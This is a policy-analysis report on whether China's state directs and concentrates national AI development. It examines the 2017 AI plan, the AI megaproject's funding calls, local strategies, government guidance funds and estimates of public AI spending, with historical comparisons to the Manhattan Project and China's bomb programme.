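# State direction and concentration of national AI development: the case of China

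## What state direction and concentration mean, and how to test for them

Private companies, state-owned firms, universities and government institutes all develop artificial intelligence (AI) in China. The Communist Party, which governs the country alone, began to pay close attention to the technology in 2017 and has since made it a national priority. Observers disagree about how far the Party also runs the work, and their disagreement matters in Washington because some people there want an American crash programme in response.

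The strong form of the claim is that one state runs one programme toward one goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI able to do most or all human cognitive work, though definitions vary. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, staged a debate on the claim between a believer and a sceptic. It used a demanding definition of AGI, systems that surpass people in essentially every cognitive field. It judged the sceptic's case stronger and added that the question "assumes a monolith where none exists."

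The claim that the Chinese state is directing a concentrated push for AGI combines three questions that can have different answers: who decides what to build, how much of the country's money, chips and research talent goes to one programme or a few organisations, and whether the aim is AGI or the use of AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. A government could order a hundred small crop-forecasting projects, which would be direction without concentration or the pursuit of AGI. Private investors could also put most of a country's chips into two companies pursuing AGI, with no minister involved. The United States is closer to this second case. Microsoft alone had put $14 billion into OpenAI, by ChinaTalk's count. We can therefore infer little about who directs a Chinese company from its founder's talk of AGI, or about what the state wants from the size of its budget.

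### Direction, steering and support

A state directs a project when it decides what to build, who will build it and for what purpose. It steers when it changes incentives through money, rules and purchasing but leaves the choice of project to others. It merely supports a field when it pays for something the whole field can use, such as university training or a tax deduction for research, without favouring any particular kind of project.

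Suppose a health ministry wants better software for reading medical scans. It can order a named institute to deliver a system by a certain date and pay the full cost. It can promise that public hospitals will buy any system that passes a test, and let firms decide whether to try. Or it can fund more doctorates in computer vision and hope that better software follows. All three options use public money, so state spending alone cannot distinguish direction from steering. A better test is what happens when a firm would rather build something else. Under steering, the firm can do so but gives up a subsidy, whereas under direction it either has no such choice or the state gives the job to someone else.

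The Chinese state's power to punish companies makes state direction harder to identify. During a crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, regulators halted the share listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute and fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion. State entities also took board seats in some firms, as the Carnegie Endowment recounts. Such actions show that the government can forbid things, but people often cite them as evidence that it directs companies, which would mean choosing the product, the team and the deadline. The difference between these powers is probably smaller in China than elsewhere, because a founder who remembers what happened to Alibaba may guess at the Party's wishes and act on them without any order. Outsiders have no good way of measuring that.

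### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the top share, the fraction of a country's AI spending that goes to its largest project. If Country A spends 100 units on a single project and Country B divides 100 units equally among 50 projects, the top share is 100 per cent in A and 2 per cent in B.

A fuller measure squares every project's share and adds the results, which gives big projects more weight. This is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to study markets. For country A the index is 1², or 1.0. For country B it is 50 × 0.02², or 0.02. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal projects that would produce the same score, here 1 and 50. Real cases usually lie in between. If a country put 40 units into one project and spread the other 60 equally over 30 small ones, its top share would be 40 per cent and its index would be 0.4² + 30 × 0.02²,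 or 0.172, about the same as for six equal projects.

The concentration index depends on what counts as one project. For fifty equal laboratories under a single ministry, it is 0.02 if each laboratory counts as a project and 1.0 if the whole ministry does. The index also doesn't measure total spending, so a country that spends very little on AI can still score 1.0 by putting its whole budget into one project. Its value is the same whether a planner or a market produced the concentration.

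### What a concentrated state effort has looked like

The usual yardsticks for size and command are American. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1946, and the Apollo programme put astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, compared their costs for the US Congress. In its most expensive year, each took 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). The Manhattan Project's share of federal spending peaked at 1.0 per cent and Apollo's at 2.2 per cent. China's annual GDP now exceeds 100 trillion yuan, so a peak of 0.4 per cent would mean more than 400 billion yuan in a single year.

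Both programmes had one organisation in charge. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the bomb project through a special district under General Leslie Groves. The engineers were unsure which fuel they could produce in quantity, so they built plants for two, uranium at Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford. NASA, the civilian space agency, ran Apollo, which took $3.0 billion of the agency's $4.5 billion in fiscal 1966. According to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Apollo's funding rose tenfold in its first few years. Anyone could also check whether each programme had met its central goal, because the bomb had to explode and the crew had to come home from the Moon.

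Stine's main subject was energy research, which differed from both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Between 1974 and 2008 the US government spent $118 billion on energy technology, in 2008 dollars, compared with $98 billion on Apollo and $22 billion on the Manhattan Project. Yet annual spending on energy research never exceeded about 0.1 per cent of GDP. The research had several goals, which sometimes conflicted, and its products had to win commercial buyers, whereas the government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket. A state can therefore spend more in total than the Manhattan Project cost without running a project like it. A drive toward AGI would face a further difficulty, because people do not agree on what would count as AGI.

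Chinese leaders have their own model in "two bombs, one satellite", a later name for the crash programme to develop nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites that began in the mid-1950s. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970. Cheung (2025) writes in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* that China was poor and could afford to fund only a few projects properly, and that the Party leadership ran them directly through a Central Special Commission from 1962.

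In *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system*, Jiang (2025), a former Party official at a nuclear-industry plant, gives a detailed, celebratory account of how the commission worked. It had fifteen members, and for the atomic bomb it drew in 26 ministries and commissions, 20 provinces and more than 900 factories, research institutes and universities. Planners set 1964 as the target date, broke the work into tasks and gave each task its own people, deadline and methods. When the economy faltered in the early 1960s, they shelved the nuclear submarine, stopped building the plutonium line and put everything into enriched uranium. The United States, which was richer, had not had to choose between the two fuels. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* quotes guidelines from 1958 that had already warned that other reconstruction projects "will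 have to take second place."

Those 900 organisations made the Chinese bomb look like a scattered effort, but they were working on one project under a single chain of command. A long list of organisations working on AI therefore does not rule out central direction. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who managed the bomb programme, left day-to-day research to the scientists, so central direction did not extend to every experiment.

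The cost of China's bomb is far less certain. *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?* (Barnett, 1966), an essay by an American army engineer, priced the plants that such a programme would need and estimated a total of $2.5 billion for 1957 to 1964. That averages roughly 0.7 per cent of Chinese output a year on the output figures Barnett used, a larger share than the American peaks. But the most common estimate at the time was about $250 million, and one scholar's figure of 2 per cent of national product could be read to imply as much as $6.8 billion. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is therefore more reliable for command and priorities than for spending.

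Chinese writers call this method of pooling resources behind a chosen goal the whole-nation system. Xi Jinping, Party leader since 2012, has revived it in a "new" form. The Party's Central Committee endorsed the new version for "key core technologies" in October 2019, and a commission chaired by Xi defined it more fully in September 2022. Cheung identifies two changes. The old planners usually gave a project to a single research outfit, whereas the new system has teams compete across industries, as they did for the Chang'e 4 Moon mission. The new system also gets part of its money from the market. In *Space Sector is Test Bed for New Whole-of-Nation System*, Burke describes the space programme as the Party's testing ground for the approach.

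On paper, the new system mixes direction with steering. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* describes a system in which the Party leadership chooses the missions but the government no longer monopolises the direction of research or the allocation of resources. The system is also mixed in practice. Cheung counts two dozen national research consortia and thousands of local ones. Central agencies assembled most of the national consortia from above, with a state-owned firm in charge, while the local ones mostly formed from below. An official who invokes the whole-nation system may mean either kind. As of early 2025, ChinaTalk saw no sign that Xi had begun using the system to pursue AGI.

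### Who governs AI in China

The Party ranks above the government. The Party's Politburo, a body of 24 led by Xi, makes the main political decisions, and a smaller Standing Committee within it holds the most power. The State Council is the cabinet, led by the premier, and its ministries turn the Party's goals into programmes and budgets. Several agencies are involved in AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology manages research programmes, the National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees high-technology industry. The Cyberspace Administration regulates what people see online.

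In 2023 the Party placed a Central Science and Technology Commission over this system. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang heads it, the science ministry acts as its secretariat, and its duties include deciding on national strategic tasks and major research projects. A central AGI programme, if one existed, would probably run through this commission, but it publishes very little. According to Cheung, the authorities have confirmed only two of its members, Ding and the minister of natural resources, and have not disclosed what its special working groups do. The commission has approved several major projects and announced one, on minerals deep in the earth.

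Below the top leadership, agencies compete for influence over AI policy. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the science ministry led in 2017, the Cyberspace Administration took over after 2020, and the economic planners then gained a growing role. Outsiders can also influence policy. When the Cyberspace Administration drafted very strict rules for generative AI in April 2023, scholars objected in print and the search company Baidu lobbied quietly, and the July version was milder.

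Provinces and cities compete as well. Many wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies in the hope of becoming the national hub. A planner who wanted a single national programme would not want this much duplication. The central leadership has tried to tighten its control, and by mid-2024 more than ten provinces had set up science commissions to match the national one, many led jointly by the provincial Party secretary and the governor.

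Ownership is a poor guide to who directs a company's work. Private firms such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have investors to satisfy, but the Party also enlists leading private companies, including Huawei, in what it calls the country's strategic scientific forces. Determining who is in charge therefore requires looking at the particular project.

### Four kinds of evidence

Outsiders have funding, industry structure, scientific publications and official statements to go on. Each should look different depending on how the state behaves.

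| Evidence | Under central direction | Under steering | In a market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | One public budget with a dominant recipient | Public money in many hands, often beside private money, for favoured fields | Private money in search of profit |
| Industry structure | A few builders of the state's choosing, with little duplication | Many builders crowding into favoured fields and cities | Open entry and frequent failure, with few survivors if size pays |
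| Publications | Selected institutes working on parts of one problem, perhaps followed by silence | Many institutes, with topics that follow the grants | Topics that suit products and careers |
| Official statements | A precise goal, a deadline and a responsible body | Lists of priorities, with incentives attached | General approval, and rules against harm |

Governments can hide even a budget, which looks the most solid of these. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department virtually unlimited funding for the Manhattan Project while, in Stine's words, they "remained completely in the dark" about it. The project was originally estimated to cost about $148 million and ended up costing $2.2 billion. Outsiders can estimate a foreign programme's cost from its visible plants, but the CIA's *Costing Nuclear Programs* cautions that even an accurate American price for a foreign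 facility may have little to do with what it cost the country that built it. Announcements can overstate spending, because promised money has not yet been spent. This matters greatly for China's government guidance funds, the public funds that invest alongside private capital. Even an accurate total does not show whether the buyer of a chip wanted AGI or a better chatbot for a bank.

A register of companies and models can show that a field is crowded, but not who directs it. China's nuclear bomb programme shows that a crowded field can still be centrally directed. Concentration doesn't prove state direction either, since two firms may dominate a market just because training large models is expensive. Scientific papers are closer evidence of what researchers do, but an institute can publish a great deal about AGI with few staff and hardly any chips. Papers also leave out work that a company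 or an army keeps secret.

Official statements need the most interpretation. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, from a project that translates Chinese technology policy, reports that the project's own translators read the 2017 national AI plan in three different ways. One saw a legacy of central planning that was "not a moonshot", another saw a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters, and a third saw a detailed plan that might enable China to overtake the United States. The Chinese phrase often translated as AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. Leaders also do not always say what they are doing. Mao Zedong, for example, dismissed the atomic bomb as a paper tiger but decided in 1955 that China would build one.

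A secret programme is the hardest case to test for, especially if it is small. The Chinese bomb needed mines and an enrichment plant, and American magazines were writing about the project years before the first test. Outsiders were much worse at estimating its cost and identifying its methods. Barnett doubted that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou could have produced enough uranium and guessed that instruments scattered through universities had made up the difference, but according to the later account in *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, the enrichment was done at Lanzhou. A hidden AGI effort on the scale of the largest American laboratories would likewise need so many chips and researchers, and so much electricity, that it would be difficult to conceal for long. A small team would be easier to hide, as would a decision the leadership had taken but not yet acted on. A lack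 of public evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that a large secret programme exists, but a very weak reason to rule out a small one.

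## The 2017 national AI plan and what was done with it

The State Council completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. According to DigiChina, experts from across the bureaucracy drafted it. Its best-known goal is to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. That goal suggests a single national programme more strongly than the rest of the text, which is mixed. The way ministries, companies and cities carried out the plan is better evidence of how unified the effort was than the plan's wording.

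### What the plan contains

The plan has four basic principles, here in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Under "systems layout", officials are to use the socialist system's capacity to concentrate forces on major undertakings, the idea behind the whole-nation system. Under "market-dominant", companies are to lead in choosing technical routes and developing product standards, while the government handles planning, policy support, security and regulation. The other two principles favour long-term research at the frontier and open-source sharing, including between civilian and military users.

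These principles could justify either a crash programme or a mostly private industry. The section on funding is closer to the second, with public funds guiding investment and the market playing the dominant role in allocating resources. The state would steer the industry, with some direction reserved for major projects.

| Target year | Intended standing | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
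| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The sums in the table are targets for the size of an industry, not budgets, and the plan contains no overall budget. For the core industry, the targets imply growth of about 22 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20 per cent a year after that.

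The plan sets out a broad research agenda, with eight areas of basic theory and eight of key technology, including natural language processing, swarm intelligence, brain-inspired chips and quantum computing. The applications include courts, traffic, care of the elderly, policing and national defence. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) sees the beginnings of a state AGI goal in this agenda, but much other commentary does not.

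The 2017 plan acknowledged that China lacked major original results and high-end chips, and had too few top researchers. Wang Zhigang, a senior official at the science ministry, listed much the same weaknesses in an interview with Xinhua, the state news agency.

### Offices, product targets and company platforms

*From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) describes how the plan's administration took shape in the first months. A Party and government group on science reform had overall charge, and a new office in the science ministry did the daily work. Fifteen other agencies joined the office, and the army had three organisations in it. Authority was much less centralised than in the Chinese bomb programme, which had a single chain of command. An advisory committee of 27 met under Pan Yunhe, a specialist in advanced manufacturing. Most members were senior academics,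 including an immunologist and an urban planner, and five came from AI companies.

In December 2017 the industry ministry issued an action plan for 2018 to 2020, with detailed targets for particular products. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), speech recognition in Chinese was to reach an average accuracy of 96 per cent by 2020, and translation between Chinese and English was to exceed 85 per cent. Face recognition in complex scenes was to identify people correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, and camera mounts on consumer drones were to hold steady to within 0.005 degrees.

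These targets gave less direction than they might seem to, because the ministry did not assign the products to particular companies and wanted market demand to drive their development. A firm selling speech software, for example, already had good reason to make it more accurate.

The education ministry followed in April 2018 with support for the field as a whole. It wanted universities to create 100 degree programmes combining AI with another subject and 50 AI institutes or research centres by 2020, according to the newspaper report *教育部发文要求推进“新工科”建设* (2018).

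The most visible step came in November 2017, when the science ministry named four firms to a "national team" and asked each to run an open innovation platform, a set of shared tools on which other companies could build products. The ministry picked the leading firm in each field: Baidu for self-driving vehicles, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek, a speech-technology company, for voice recognition. According to Triolo and Goodrich, none of the four initiatives was new, and officials seemed keen to take credit for them.

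The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, made a similar choice when it listed 14 AI projects for support in 2018. The list included Alibaba's "City Brain", which manages urban traffic, and several face-recognition systems. Triolo and Goodrich thought Alibaba would almost certainly have paid for its project anyway, and that most of the other companies had ample venture capital. They expected government purchasing, which is also a form of steering, to matter more than grants once cities began to buy such systems in quantity.

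### The AI megaproject

The "New Generation AI" major project, usually called the AI megaproject, is the part of the plan that most resembles a national programme. The plan's drafters described it as the "1" in a "1+N" scheme, in which "N" meant all the existing research programmes that would also do some AI. China's Ministry of Science and Technology ran the project through calls for proposals. It first issued a guide for applicants for 2018, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*, followed by guides for 2020, 2021 and 2022.

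| Call | Planned state money | Research tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 million yuan | 16 | New neural networks, causal reasoning, chip standards |
| 2020 | 560 million yuan | 22 | Brain-like networks, translation, marking of school exams |
| 2021 | 534 million yuan | 21 | Training chips, livestock disease, tracing of epidemics |
| 2022 | 472 million yuan | 16 | AI for science, basic theory, research on AI legislation |

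The four calls total 2.44 billion yuan, roughly $360 million at the exchange rates of the time, for projects that mostly ran for several years. The ministry's limits allowed at most 149 projects under the first three calls. If it had funded all 149, the average grant under those calls would have been about 13 million yuan, or $2 million. Many of the larger projects could split their grant among up to ten organisations.

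In its 2021 notice announcing the call, the ministry still told applicants to bring together the country's best teams and concentrate their efforts on tackling problems jointly, but each team could do so only within its own small project. One task that year was to diagnose disease in pigs and poultry automatically, through a service covering at least 400 million chickens and 20 million pigs.

Within these limits, the state directed the work of the AI megaproject but did not concentrate it. The ministry wrote the tasks, often with exact specifications, and chose the winners. The 2021 call, for example, required a training chip to use no more than 300 watts and perform at least 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second. For many tasks, the ministry would fund two projects only if their scores were close and their technical approaches clearly different, and it would review both before deciding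 how to continue. The Manhattan Project also backed two routes at once, at a vastly greater cost.

The ministry expected to pay only part of the cost. In 2018 applicants for the technology tasks had to put in at least one yuan for each yuan from the state, and those working on chips had to put in two. By 2021 the two-to-one rule covered most tasks outside basic theory, and the farming tasks required four to one. Companies and local governments would therefore bear most of the cost of the applied work, which gave them a reason to propose projects they already wanted.

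The choice of tasks also suggests that the ministry had not chosen large models as the route to AGI. General-purpose language models appeared in the 2020 call as one product of a task on understanding meaning in natural language. That task was one of 22 and was open to at most four projects, with no more than two organisations each. In the same year, OpenAI released GPT-3, the forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Chinese leaders at the time understood AI mainly through applications such as surveillance cameras and industrial automation, and the calls were consistent with that view.

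The megaproject was at the centre of the plan, but it was small and did not stand out in size among Chinese research programmes. According to China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2017), a separate programme for cloud computing and big data offered 625 million yuan in its 2018 call. Baidu had announced an extra $1.5 billion over three years for its self-driving programme alone, about four times the sum of the megaproject's four calls. The megaproject was only one channel for public money. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, an American research centre, identified $138 million of potentially comparable Chinese non-defence AI research spending in 2018.

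### Cities and provinces

Cities including Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Chengdu and Wuhan wrote their own AI strategies, as did provinces from Guangdong in the south to Liaoning in the north-east. In December 2017, Shanghai signed an agreement with 15 leading AI organisations to form a cluster in the city. A development zone in Wuhan set up a fund of 200 million yuan a year to recruit talent and encourage innovation, which is more than two-fifths of what the megaproject offered nationally in its 2022 call.

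The most convincing explanation for this rush, from MacroPolo's *The Plan*, is that the national goal signalled to mayors, university presidents and provincial transport chiefs that they would be rewarded for promoting AI. They responded by buying AI products, subsidising companies and adapting roads and regulations. The central government did not have to tell each of them what to do, and it could not have drawn up a detailed roadmap for a technology with so many uses.

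Local officials mostly chose applications, many of them for surveillance, and did much less for basic research, which was also a goal of the plan. A mayor can show visitors a traffic system within a year or two, but a new theory of machine learning may never benefit the city. MacroPolo expected some of the projects to fail and others to distort markets. Some projects barely got started. Beijing announced an AI park in its Mentougou district in January 2018, but Triolo and Goodrich saw no major resources behind it and expected companies to prefer established centres such as Zhongguancun, the capital's technology district.

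### How observers read the plan at the time

Within two weeks of the plan's release, DigiChina's translators disagreed about it in three essays, published together as *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). Rogier Creemers explained the plan by the way Chinese officials make policy. In his account, they start from the main problem of the period, then the gap between people's material needs and the country's productivity, and derive layers of smaller problems from it. AI became one more way to tackle hospital costs, city traffic and the conduct of civil servants. He wrote that the plan, unlike the Moon programme, had a long wish list and little explanation of how to fulfil it. He thought some phrases were there only to placate rival agencies, but he still expected the government to commit considerable resources to the plan.

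Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the science ministry as a likely beneficiary of the plan. The ministry had been losing influence, and the plan linked AI to almost every notable science programme and placed the new office inside the ministry. They doubted that government scientists would lead AI development, because private companies had the data and could pay more for talent.

Elsa Kania gave more weight to the plan's detail. She saw an extensive research agenda backed by sustained attention and significant funding, and thought China might eventually surpass the United States. She also expected the Party to try to direct AI toward its own interests.

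The megaproject's work on exam marking and pig diseases fits Creemers's reading well, and the ministry's control of it fits Triolo and Webster's. The calls for proposals give less support to Kania's expectation of massive funding, although they exclude spending by cities and investment funds. Her forecast that China might rival the United States has proved more accurate. Carnegie places Chinese models at the global frontier by 2025, but this does not show how much the plan contributed.

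### Which came first, the plan or the boom?

By February 2018 Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich were also arguing that the government was riding a wave of private development already well under way. Investment figures give this some support. According to Carnegie, Chinese companies' share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, when the American share was 38 per cent. The number of deals had begun to climb early in 2017, before the State Council published its plan in late July. Both Chinese and foreign investors were putting in money.

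Triolo and Goodrich also ranked the forces behind the boom. They put first the big internet companies, which had realised that AI could use their enormous stores of data. Founders with advanced technology, many of them educated abroad, came next, followed by newer entrepreneurs hoping to join in. Spin-offs from government research institutes came last.

The annual figures don't separate the months before the 2017 plan from those after it, and the government had already shown interest in AI. The planning agency issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016, and the State Council's "Internet Plus" plan of 2015 mentioned the technology. Investors may have been responding to those documents or to rumours of a larger plan. The timing therefore rules out the 2017 plan as the cause of the whole boom, but policy may still have contributed to it.

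The leadership's own attention came comparatively late. In December 2017 Xi chaired a Politburo study session on big data and called for agencies to share more of it. He devoted another session to AI itself on 31 October 2018, when the four platform companies had already been at work for years. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the plan's advisory committee, gave the lecture. Xi called AI a strategic technology for the coming industrial transformation and said that China must control its own core technologies. Every ministry and province learns from such sessions what the leader cares about, but the sessions do not allocate budgets.

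### Targets and outcomes

China appears to have passed the plan's 2025 target for the core AI industry early. Official estimates put the industry's output above 500 billion yuan by 2023, and the target was 400 billion. The comparison is loose, because the plan did not define the core industry and an estimate can grow when statisticians count more companies. DigiChina suggests that even the drafters might call their targets educated guesses. The industry might still have grown by a fifth each year without the plan, since its largest firms were already investing heavily.

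Progress on the technical targets was less even. In the early 2020s Chinese companies dominated the world market for face recognition, and China had become the largest producer of AI research papers. On those measures it had kept pace, as the plan required for 2020. According to Carnegie, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that China had fallen behind in generative AI despite years of investment. Chinese models had largely caught up by early 2025. *The Plan*, a retrospective by the ChinAI Archive, reports substantial progress in commercial applications, patents and talent but continuing difficulties in basic research and advanced chips, both of which the drafters had named as weaknesses in 2017.

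The government had the most control over the plan's targets for law, where no company or foreign government stood in its way, but it still changed course when its priorities changed. The plan called for an initial set of AI laws and regulations by 2025. Regulators issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI between 2022 and 2023. But the authorities postponed a comprehensive AI law when economic growth weakened and they wanted Chinese companies to catch up with American ones.

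The strongest argument that the plan made a difference is that it gave local officials a reason to buy AI systems and subsidise companies, and probably led to some sales that would otherwise have come later or not at all. It is unknown how much of the industry's growth came from this. Finding out would require comparing cities that took up the plan eagerly with similar cities that did not, but the eager cities were often the ones where AI companies already wanted to be.

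### Priority, permission and money

Chips show that a Chinese plan can be a poor guide to spending. The 2017 plan listed high-end chips among the country's main gaps, and the industry ministry set performance targets for AI processors five months later. Yet in early 2018 Triolo and Goodrich found no serious state effort to catch up in graphics processors, the chips that companies were using to train AI. The national chip fund had invested in one Chinese maker, whose technology was about ten years behind. Meanwhile, China was investing more than $40 billion in memory chips and chip manufacturing. Goodrich worked for the American chip industry's trade association and so was not a neutral observer, but the contrast in investment is too large to be explained by bias.

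The government could concentrate money on a technology when it chose to, but naming AI chips in a plan did not mean it had chosen to do so for them. Earlier national campaigns for the internet of things (2008) and big data (2013) had appeared to peter out. A plan of this kind is good evidence of what the leadership considers important and what officials and companies may safely promote, but much weaker evidence of who will receive money or how much. Finding that out requires looking at calls for proposals and the Chinese state's investment funds.

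## State investment funds and how much they spend on AI

Many of the largest figures cited for Chinese state support for AI come from government guidance funds. These funds had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in committed capital at the end of 2024, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The four calls of the AI megaproject offered less than a three-thousandth of that amount. But guidance funds serve every industry the state favours, they spend over many years, and some of the promised money never arrives.

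### How a guidance fund works

A ministry, province or city starts a guidance fund by pledging public money and inviting others to add to it. According to *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), foreign models included In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that serves the American intelligence agencies, and Israel's Yozma programme. From about 2014 the central government promoted guidance funds as a replacement for older, inefficient subsidies. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) counts an average of 238 new local funds a year between 2013 and 2018, when the rules on this kind of spending were comparatively lax.

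The sponsor usually sets up the fund as a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the investment decisions and limited partners mainly supply money. A government agency typically acts as general partner and keeps a veto. The public money comes from taxes and land sales. Much of the partners' money, which officials call "social capital", comes from state-owned companies and state-run banks rather than private investors. Acharya and Arnold describe a small public pledge that attracts a much larger outside sum, but Beraja and colleagues say the government usually supplies most of the money.

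A fund can buy shares in companies directly or put money into other funds whose managers choose the companies. Beraja and colleagues found that 73 per cent of the money went into other funds. A national venture fund launched in 2025, for example, has three tiers: a national company finances regional funds, which finance smaller funds, which private venture firms typically run. The ministries at the top therefore rarely choose which companies get the money. Wang adds that government investors still interfere more than most Western limited partners, and sometimes veto or select companies.

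Each layer attaches its own conditions. Local sponsors commonly require a company to bring some investment back to the area, for example by opening a factory there. This practice is known as *fan tou*. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before their next review. A robotics start-up with a ten-year research plan may therefore assign its engineers to a project the city can show off sooner.

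Investors ideally want to sell their shares after the company has listed on a stock exchange. According to Wang, more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals also require the company to buy back the investor's stake with interest if it misses a listing deadline or a revenue target, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court gives investors only six months to demand a buyback once they are entitled to one, so they hurry to claim before others do.

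A fund with a nominal life of 15 or 20 years can thus demand returns within three to five years. In July 2026 Xi urged financiers to "invest early, invest small, invest for the long term", as Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. But the contracts discourage this kind of investment, and they suit a company with a product to sell much better than a laboratory pursuing AGI, unless the laboratory can also show rapid growth.

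### Why the headline sums mislead

Suppose a city announces a fund of 10 billion yuan for advanced technology. It pledges 2 billion and expects its partners to contribute 8 billion, but they contribute only 3 billion, so the fund has 5 billion. It invests this over ten years, at an average of 500 million a year. A quarter goes to AI companies, which therefore receive an average of 125 million yuan a year. If 1 billion of the city's money came from a provincial guidance fund, adding up the capital of both funds would count that billion twice.

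By 2022, Chinese officials had set up 2,107 guidance funds with a combined target of 12.84 trillion yuan, but the funds had raised only 6.51 trillion, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Wang's later figure of 7.7 trillion yuan is the registered capital of 2,178 funds, which is money promised but not necessarily paid in. It includes partnerships that build infrastructure. Without those, the total falls to 6.44 trillion yuan, against a target of 10.39 trillion.

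The newest funds are easy to count twice because the state took money for its national AI fund from the third phase of its chip fund. To avoid double counting, Beraja and colleagues followed shareholdings through up to four layers of funds until they could link more than 90 per cent of the money to companies that make something.

The label "AI" is applied to many kinds of company. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), a note for the data company PitchBook, lists the largest AI venture deals in China since 2023. The largest went to Rokid, which makes augmented-reality gadgets, and the second largest to AVATR, which makes electric cars. Beraja and colleagues identified 1.4 million AI firms by searching companies' registered descriptions for terms including "big data", "robotics" and "automation".

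Even an accurate total of investment in AI companies would not measure spending on AI research, because a start-up can spend the money on sales staff or rent, and the investor hopes to get it back. Acharya and Arnold therefore treat guidance funds separately from research budgets. They argue that a fair comparison with the United States would have to include American private investment in AI companies.

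### Estimates of public spending

In 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, said that spending on AI systems in China had reached $12 billion in 2017 and would grow to at least $70 billion by 2020. Commentators often repeated these figures as government research spending, though she had not said that the money all came from the government or that it was for research. Acharya and Arnold, of CSET, examined whether such sums were plausible.

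One estimate of China's public spending on AI research starts from the 436.7 billion yuan that the finance ministry reported for all public research and development in 2018. It puts AI's share of basic research at 1 to 3 per cent, based on a search of National Natural Science Foundation grants. For applied work, it uses the calls for proposals of another large research programme, in which 22 of 594 sub-projects met a strict test of relevance to AI and 85 met a looser one. The estimate adjusts these counts for funding and puts AI's share at 3 to 10 per cent. The military figure is closer to guesswork. The ministry's accounts left 308.8 billion yuan of science spending unexplained, and the estimate assumes that some or all of this was military and that AI took 1 to 10 per cent of the research within it.

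The total came to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold summarised this as a few billion dollars and asked readers to rely only on the order of magnitude. They were more confident that the total was not in the tens of billions. The total was of roughly the same order as the US government's planned spending for 2020.

The CSET estimate predates ChatGPT, and nothing comparable exists for recent years. China's public budget for science and technology was 833 billion yuan in 2018. *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*, from China Banking News, puts it at 1.24 trillion yuan in 2025. If AI had kept the same share of the budget, the CSET range would now be roughly $3 billion to $12 billion. Its share has probably risen, but nobody outside the government knows by how much. One of the few visible commitments to generative AI was small. In December 2023 the Natural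 Science Foundation announced plans for six basic research projects, according to *Ngor Luong Testimony* (Luong, 2024).

Acharya and Arnold also made a rough estimate for guidance funds. They found 48 funds with a plausible interest in AI and combined fundraising targets of $628 billion. Guidance funds in general had raised no more than a third of their targets, so these 48 would have had at most $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of their capital each year, an unusually fast pace, they would have spent about $40 billion in 2018. Acharya and Arnold then assumed that the funds were about twice as focused on AI as the research programmes, which gave an estimate of $2 billion to $8 billion for AI, though they thought the true figure was probably lower. The Science and Technology Policy Institute put the upper limit for guidance-fund investment in AI that year at $6 billion, and judged that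 nobody could credibly estimate China's wider public spending on non-defence AI research.

Beraja and colleagues started from the companies and arrived at a much larger figure. They combined two investment databases with China's company register and found that government funds had put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of about $19 million per firm. The amounts grew steadily from 2015. If the funds had invested the whole sum in the last ten years of that period, the average would be about $18 billion a year, well above either estimate for 2018.

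The broad definition of AI probably explains much of the difference. PitchBook's figures for AI venture deals in China total about $105 billion from state and private investors for 2016 to 2023. The economists' data put government investment alone at $184 billion, about 75% more. Their data begin earlier and include stakes that PitchBook would not class as venture deals, but they must also include many companies that PitchBook would not class as AI. The $184 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of state investment in companies with some connection to AI, but a poor measure of what the state has spent on developing AI.

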